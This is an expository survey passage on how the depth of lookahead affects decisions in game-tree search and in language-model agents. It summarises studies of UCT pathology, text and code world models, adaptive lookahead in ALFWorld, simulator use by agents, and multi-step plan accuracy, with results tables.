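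They invented games in which a player with a won position always has at least one winning move. Each other move has a fixed probability, the *critical rate*, of giving up the win. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake, while at 1 only one move wins. The games were 50 moves deep. To imitate a realistic evaluation function, they drew scores at random from those the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and let UCT examine between 10 and 100,000 positions.

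At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made UCT's decisions worse at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Deeper minimax search also led to worse decisions in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

UCT can fail even if it evaluates every position perfectly, because it averages scores. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the game is the same as the tree in the two-move example. The table shows the share of positions that are truly won for the program after each of its first moves.

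| Moves from the start | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The gap halves with every level, so a program that explores all moves equally and averages the results can hardly tell the two moves apart. Minimax with perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT fails this way if its preference for rarely tried moves is strong enough. The proof requires setting that preference extremely high, to about 330 for a search of 100 positions when scores lie between 0 and 1, but the problem appeared at much lower settings in their experiments.

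Chess can be almost as unforgiving as these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate critical rates for about 20,000 positions in each of several samples, and 40 to 50 per cent of the positions had a rate above 0.9. But the rate varies between positions in chess, while it is constant in the artificial games. The evaluations in the artificial games also have independent errors and don't improve with depth, which makes pathology more likely. UCT showed little sign of pathology in Pearl's game, though only small versions were feasible to test.

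Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test whether UCT is pathological in any real game. They recommend that designers measure the quality of UCT's decisions at several amounts of search in their own application before increasing its search time.

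## Lookahead in agents built on language models

A single language model can do all of a planner's tasks, which are to propose actions, predict their results and judge which result is best. Researchers test such agents on tasks described in text, such as tidying a simulated house or buying a product from a website. Unlike a chess program, a language model usually has to guess what its actions will do. Its lookahead can fail even when those guesses are right, because the model may misinterpret them.

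### Text world models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. A designer can use one as a world model by giving it a description of the current state and an action, then having it write what the agent would observe next. For example, given that the delivery robot is at the depot with one parcel and takes the ring road, the model might write that the robot has reached the bridge and traffic is standing still. Adding another action to that text and running the model again gives the second step of a rollout.

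A general-purpose language model can already predict that a fridge will cool food, but it lacks the details of a particular task. Researchers therefore often train it on recorded steps, so that it gives a higher probability to the observation that followed each action.

When such a model errs, it often gets a whole fact wrong. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts a door has opened when it is still closed. The agent plans to enter the next room, and it may keep relying on the false prediction even after the attempt fails. In the paper's tests, such errors became more common and success fell as tasks got longer. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the tests used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, instead of the model itself.

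### Planning horizon and task length

An agent can finish a task longer than its planning horizon because it sees the real result of every action. It can complete a task of 200 actions while looking only one action ahead, as long as each observation makes the next action clear. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the household tasks took about eight actions on average and the science experiments about 15, but the agent never simulated more than five steps in the household tasks or eight in the experiments.

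Agents can learn to finish longer tasks without planning further ahead, by getting each action right more often. Suppose an agent can't recover from mistakes and gets each action right 99 per cent of the time. It has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 actions. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 actions.

An agent's planning horizon is also hard to observe, because a language model that reasons in text before acting may think about later steps without running a simulation. Experiments that add a simulator measure what explicit lookahead adds to whatever planning the model already does.

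### Success by depth of lookahead

Liu and colleagues measured how the depth of lookahead affects the predictions and the agent's success in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cooling an object in the fridge and then putting it in the right place. Their main agent was Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters, and they trained the same type of model to predict observations.

Before each real action, the agent proposes an action and the world model predicts the result, and they repeat this for k steps. The agent then reads the imagined sequence and chooses its real action, which may differ from the first one it proposed.

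To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues split the predicted and real states into simple facts, such as where an object is. They then calculate an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model predicted. If the model predicts eight facts, six of them true, and the real state contains ten, the shares are 75 and 60 per cent and the F1 score is 0.67.

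The F1 score fell as the rollouts got longer. The agent's success rate rose up to three steps and then fell, as one would expect if looking further ahead helps until the predictions become too unreliable.

Model error may be only part of the explanation. A longer rollout also gives the agent more text to read, which could distract it even if every prediction were correct. Repeating the test with an exact simulator at each depth would help separate the two effects.

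### Letting the agent choose the depth

In Liu and colleagues' full method, the agent chooses before each action how many steps to look ahead, from zero to five in ALFWorld. In one version the agent reads the situation and picks the number itself, and in the other a small added network learns to pick it. The table compares both versions with other methods on 140 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-8B choosing the actions in every case.

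| Method | Trained on the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each action | No | 19.3% |
| Tree search through a language model | No | 28.6% |
| Choosing among several proposed actions | No | 36.4% |
| Adaptive lookahead | No | 41.4% |
| Imitating expert records | Yes | 70.7% |
| Adaptive lookahead without reinforcement learning | Yes | 71.4% |
| Choosing among several proposed actions | Yes | 78.1% |
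| Imitation plus learning to predict results | Yes | 82.1% |
| Adaptive lookahead, full training | Yes | 88.6% |

Adaptive lookahead succeeded more often than choosing among several proposed actions without a world model. Both used about the same amount of computing, so extra computing alone doesn't account for the higher success rate. Adaptive lookahead also did better than choosing the depth at random, and better than any fixed depth while using less computing.

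The lead over the next best method is only nine tasks out of 140, which could be due to chance. The effect of reinforcement learning is much clearer. Without it, the agent solved one more task than plain imitation. But reinforcement learning also improves the agent's choice of actions, so better choices of depth can't explain the whole gain.

A larger world model didn't necessarily help. The untrained agent did worse with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model from 2025 that had not been trained on ALFWorld, than with 8-billion-parameter models that had. Most of the gap disappeared after the agent learned to use DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions.

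### What the depth rule learns

The network that picks the depth first learns from labels. For each recorded expert action, Liu and colleagues try every depth k and calculate

ln(probability of the expert's action after reading k simulated steps) − 0.2k

The depth with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.50 without lookahead, 0.70 after one simulated step and 0.75 after two. The scores are −0.69, −0.56 and −0.69, so the label is one step. Each extra step is penalised, so it raises the score only if it makes the expert's action at least 22 per cent more likely.

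These labels may be a poor guide to how many steps ahead the predictions are reliable. The simulated steps follow the expert's actions, so if the agent can see those actions in the simulation, even one step reveals the action it is supposed to choose.

During reinforcement learning, the agent then receives the task's reward minus 0.2 for every simulated step and 0.01 for every real one. If finishing a task earns 1 point, a total of five simulated steps cancels that reward. The agent would therefore learn to keep its rollouts short even if the world model were perfect.

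Liu and colleagues argue that their results support keeping lookahead within the model's reliable range. But neither the labels nor the reward measures prediction error, so the agent can learn about errors only indirectly, because misleading predictions make it fail more often. Methods that end a rollout when several models disagree respond to uncertainty more directly.

The agent looked further ahead in environments with longer tasks. This may be partly because the designers allowed up to eight simulated steps in the science experiments but only five in the household tasks.

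### Calibration of text forecasts

The F1 score measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the world model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. A text model's confidence in a fact is hard to read directly because the model gives a probability to each sentence, and many different sentences can state the same fact, each with only part of the fact's total probability.

A designer could instead generate many rollouts from the same state and count how often a fact appears. If the door is open at the third step in seven rollouts out of ten, the forecast probability of an open door at that step is 70 per cent. Comparing these forecasts with real outcomes at each depth would show whether calibration gets worse along a rollout, as it generally did in the hospital-records model. A text model's forecasts could become overconfident if its rollouts kept repeating the same mistakes.

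An agent that reads only one rollout can't tell that the prediction for the first step is nearly certain and the one for the fifth is a guess, so a short horizon is a reasonable safeguard. With several rollouts, the agent could see which distant predictions recur and use those, though they could still be wrong.

The drawback is the extra computing time. Even with one rollout per decision, Liu and colleagues' agent typically took 14 seconds to choose an action, including about 8 seconds of simulation. Running ten rollouts one after another would take more than a minute.

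### Planning through wrong predictions

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which even two steps of lookahead did harm. The agent manages a software team with a backlog of features to ship. Shipping quickly creates technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that cause bugs later. After 12 steps, the score is the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the debt.

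The world model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, which predicted each next state from the rules of this world. In eight 20-step rollouts, it made its first mistake after 1.4 steps on average, so at least seven of the eight contained a mistake by the second step. In another world, about sharing the fruit of an orchard, the first mistake came after 11.2 steps on average. The same language model can therefore predict reliably for one step in one world and about ten in another.

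Schwoebel and colleagues also had the language model write the rules as a program, and accepted the program only if it ran without breaking certain conditions. The program's predictions were exactly right in all 24 rollouts across three worlds, while the language model's step-by-step predictions went wrong in every one. The next table shows the scores of agents that planned with each model and of agents that used no model.

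| How the agent chose actions | Steps of lookahead | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Search through the true environment | 3 | 7.5 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Simple fixed rule | None | 5.0 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions | None | 3.8 | – |
| Search through the language model | 2 | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the language model worked worse than acting at random, and Schwoebel and colleagues report that it steered the agent away from productive actions entirely. False predictions may not be the only cause. When the model's reply was not a readable state, the software treated the action as having changed nothing, so shipping a feature would look pointless even if the model had predicted its effects correctly. The researchers did not record how often this happened.

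The comparison also covers only one 12-step task. The agent using the language model looked ahead two steps and the agent using the program looked ahead three, because three steps through the language model would have taken too long. A two-step search through the program would have shown how much of the gap came from the shorter horizon. The result shows that lookahead through a poor model can be worse than none, but not how often this happens or whether larger language models have the same problem.

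Writing the rules as a program helps only if the program is right. The same language model wrote perfectly accurate programs for worlds with four interacting rules, but accuracy fell to 53 per cent with eight rules and 15 per cent with sixteen. Given examples of what had happened instead of the rules, it wrote a program that got 43 per cent of the test cases right. Two larger models did no better, probably because the examples didn't contain enough information to identify the rules. For many tasks nobody can write down the rules, so an agent still has to rely on a learned model.

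### When exact simulations don't help

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) removed model error by using an exact copy of the environment as the simulator. At each turn, the agent could act for real or try an action in the copy and see the result. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

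The table shows results for nine models that can read both text and images. It gives the share of tasks in which each model used the simulator at least once, and the model's average success rate with and without access to the simulator.

| Model | Released | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18% | 40% | 36% |
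| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2025 | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with an exact simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. Their average gains of 1 and 2 points could easily be due to chance, and so could any one of the 4-point losses. GPT-5's success rate rose more on two of the tasks, from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban, but fell slightly in the navigation task.

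Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the failures to find their causes. Agents often kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress. They also misread results or lost track of the goal. In a separate test on questions about images, agents could use a video generator as the simulator, but access to it made almost no difference. Agents in this test tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them instead.

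Agents that used the simulator more often had lower success rates. This doesn't show that simulation caused the failures, because agents stuck on hard tasks are also likely to ask for more simulations. In a stronger test, the agents had to simulate before acting. Average success fell on every task, and it fell by more than when simulation was optional.

The rules of the experiment may explain part of this. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does, so an agent that has to simulate every action first can take only about half as many real actions. Each simulation also starts from the agent's current position, so the experiment mainly tests checks of the next action, not long rollouts. An agent that handles short checks badly would probably not do better with long ones, but the experiment can't show at what depth simulation stops being useful.

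Improving a world model's predictions may not be enough to justify a longer planning horizon. The agent also has to know when to simulate, how the result should affect its choice, and when to stop simulating and act.

### Early mistakes from too little lookahead

An agent that doesn't look ahead at all makes different mistakes. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these mistakes in agents that answer questions by following links in a database. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent has to go from the film to the director and then to a birthplace. The agent knows exactly where each link leads, so its model of the database has no errors, but it has to judge which links are worth following.

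They compared four ways of choosing a link:

- Single-step choice takes the link that looks best now.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths but still ranks them by how good each link looked when the agent added it.
- Simple lookahead follows each link for two steps and compares the total scores.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps and has a language model compare them. It uses the results to choose one link, then searches again from there.

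Some links are traps that look good at first but lead away from the answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often each method chose a trap at the first step, when a better link was always available. The table also shows when the agent was first no longer on any of the best paths, how often it still found the answer after that, and its average accuracy on a set of complex questions.

| Method | Chose a trap first | First mistake, in steps | Recovered after a mistake | Correct answers |
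|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Agents without lookahead usually went wrong within two steps and rarely recovered. Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step was to blame by choosing it for the agents. All the methods they compared did about equally well when the first step was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. Beam search explores more paths than single-step choice, but it chose traps even more often because it ranked paths by the same short-sighted scores.

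These tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Lookahead could matter more than model size. In one set-up, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE answered 73.9 per cent of the complex questions, while GPT-4o with single-step choice answered 68.6 per cent. FLARE also beat the other methods when they all processed the same amount of text.

FLARE looks further ahead than simple lookahead, but it also searches more paths and scores them differently, so the table doesn't show what the third step alone adds.

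Wang and colleagues also prove how much a short lookahead can cost in the worst case. If a task lasts H steps, no reward is larger than R_max and the agent looks k steps ahead, there are tasks in which it loses at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

compared with the best policy, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, this is 49 for an agent that looks one step ahead, 24 for three steps and 9 for nine.

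The proof uses a chain of forks. At each fork, the two paths look identical for k steps, and then one of them gives a reward. The agent ignores everything beyond its last simulated step, so it sees no difference between the paths, takes the wrong one by default and comes to the next fork. A good value function would assign the two paths different values at the end of the lookahead, so the bound doesn't apply to agents that have one.

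When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o exact predictions, its success fell by 4 points. Wang and colleagues also gave it exact predictions, but their method, FLARE, raised its accuracy on complex questions by 10 to 15 points. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the difference is that in FLARE a search program decides what to simulate and combines the results, while the language model only suggests links and compares paths. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the language model had to manage the whole process itself.

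FLARE also raised the success rate of a GPT-4o-mini agent on 200 ALFWorld tasks, from 61.3 per cent without lookahead to 77.8 per cent. A similar search without replanning reached 73.5 per cent.

### Planning several actions at once

Some agents write down several actions, or a whole plan, before they see any results. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models do this. In one part of the test, a model read the record of a partly finished task and predicted the next one, two or three actions, such as searching a database or opening a file. A language model judged whether the answer was correct. All 12 models were most accurate when predicting one action and least accurate when predicting three.

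Some decline in accuracy is unavoidable as plans get longer, even if later actions are no harder to choose than the first. A model that gets each action right 80 per cent of the time gets three in a row right only 51 per cent of the time. The right third action may also depend on what the first two reveal, which the model can't know yet. The decline is a reason to wait for results before choosing later actions, but it doesn't show that thinking three actions ahead makes the first action worse.

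In another part of the test, models had to write a complete plan from the start. The table compares their accuracy on whole plans with their accuracy on the next one to three actions.

| Model | Released | Whole plan | Next one to three actions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 19.5% | 57.6% | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 21.8% | 60.2% | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 36.5% | 66.6% | 30.1 |
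| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 55.0% | 69.2% | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 71.3% | 80.1% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 2.9 |

The two columns cover different tasks, but a smaller comparison on 300 shared cases also found that whole plans were harder. The gap is much smaller for the strongest models, so a limit on plan length that suits GPT-4o may be too strict for GPT-5. All the results on language models here may not hold for newer or stronger models, because none of the models in these studies is newer than late 2025, and most of the experiments on depth used small models or models from 2024.

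Even the strongest models wrote less accurate long plans when Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list of available ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 22 points on whole plans but by only 7 on next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12 points on whole plans and 1 point on next actions. A model that writes a whole plan has to choose a tool many times without feedback, so it has more chances to pick a wrong one and build on the mistake.

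Reviewing a long plan before acting on it can remove some of its errors. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro criticised plans by GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model then revised its own plan. On simulated customer-service tasks, the revised plans raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro was a much better planner than the other three models, so the gains may partly reflect its ability.

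Models could also improve their plans without a stronger critic. Sun and colleagues gave six open models a list of common errors and asked them to review their own answers. Accuracy on whole plans rose by 13 to 29 points for all six. Accuracy on the next actions did not rise for any model and fell by up to 17 points for five, because the models sometimes replaced a correct action with a worse one.
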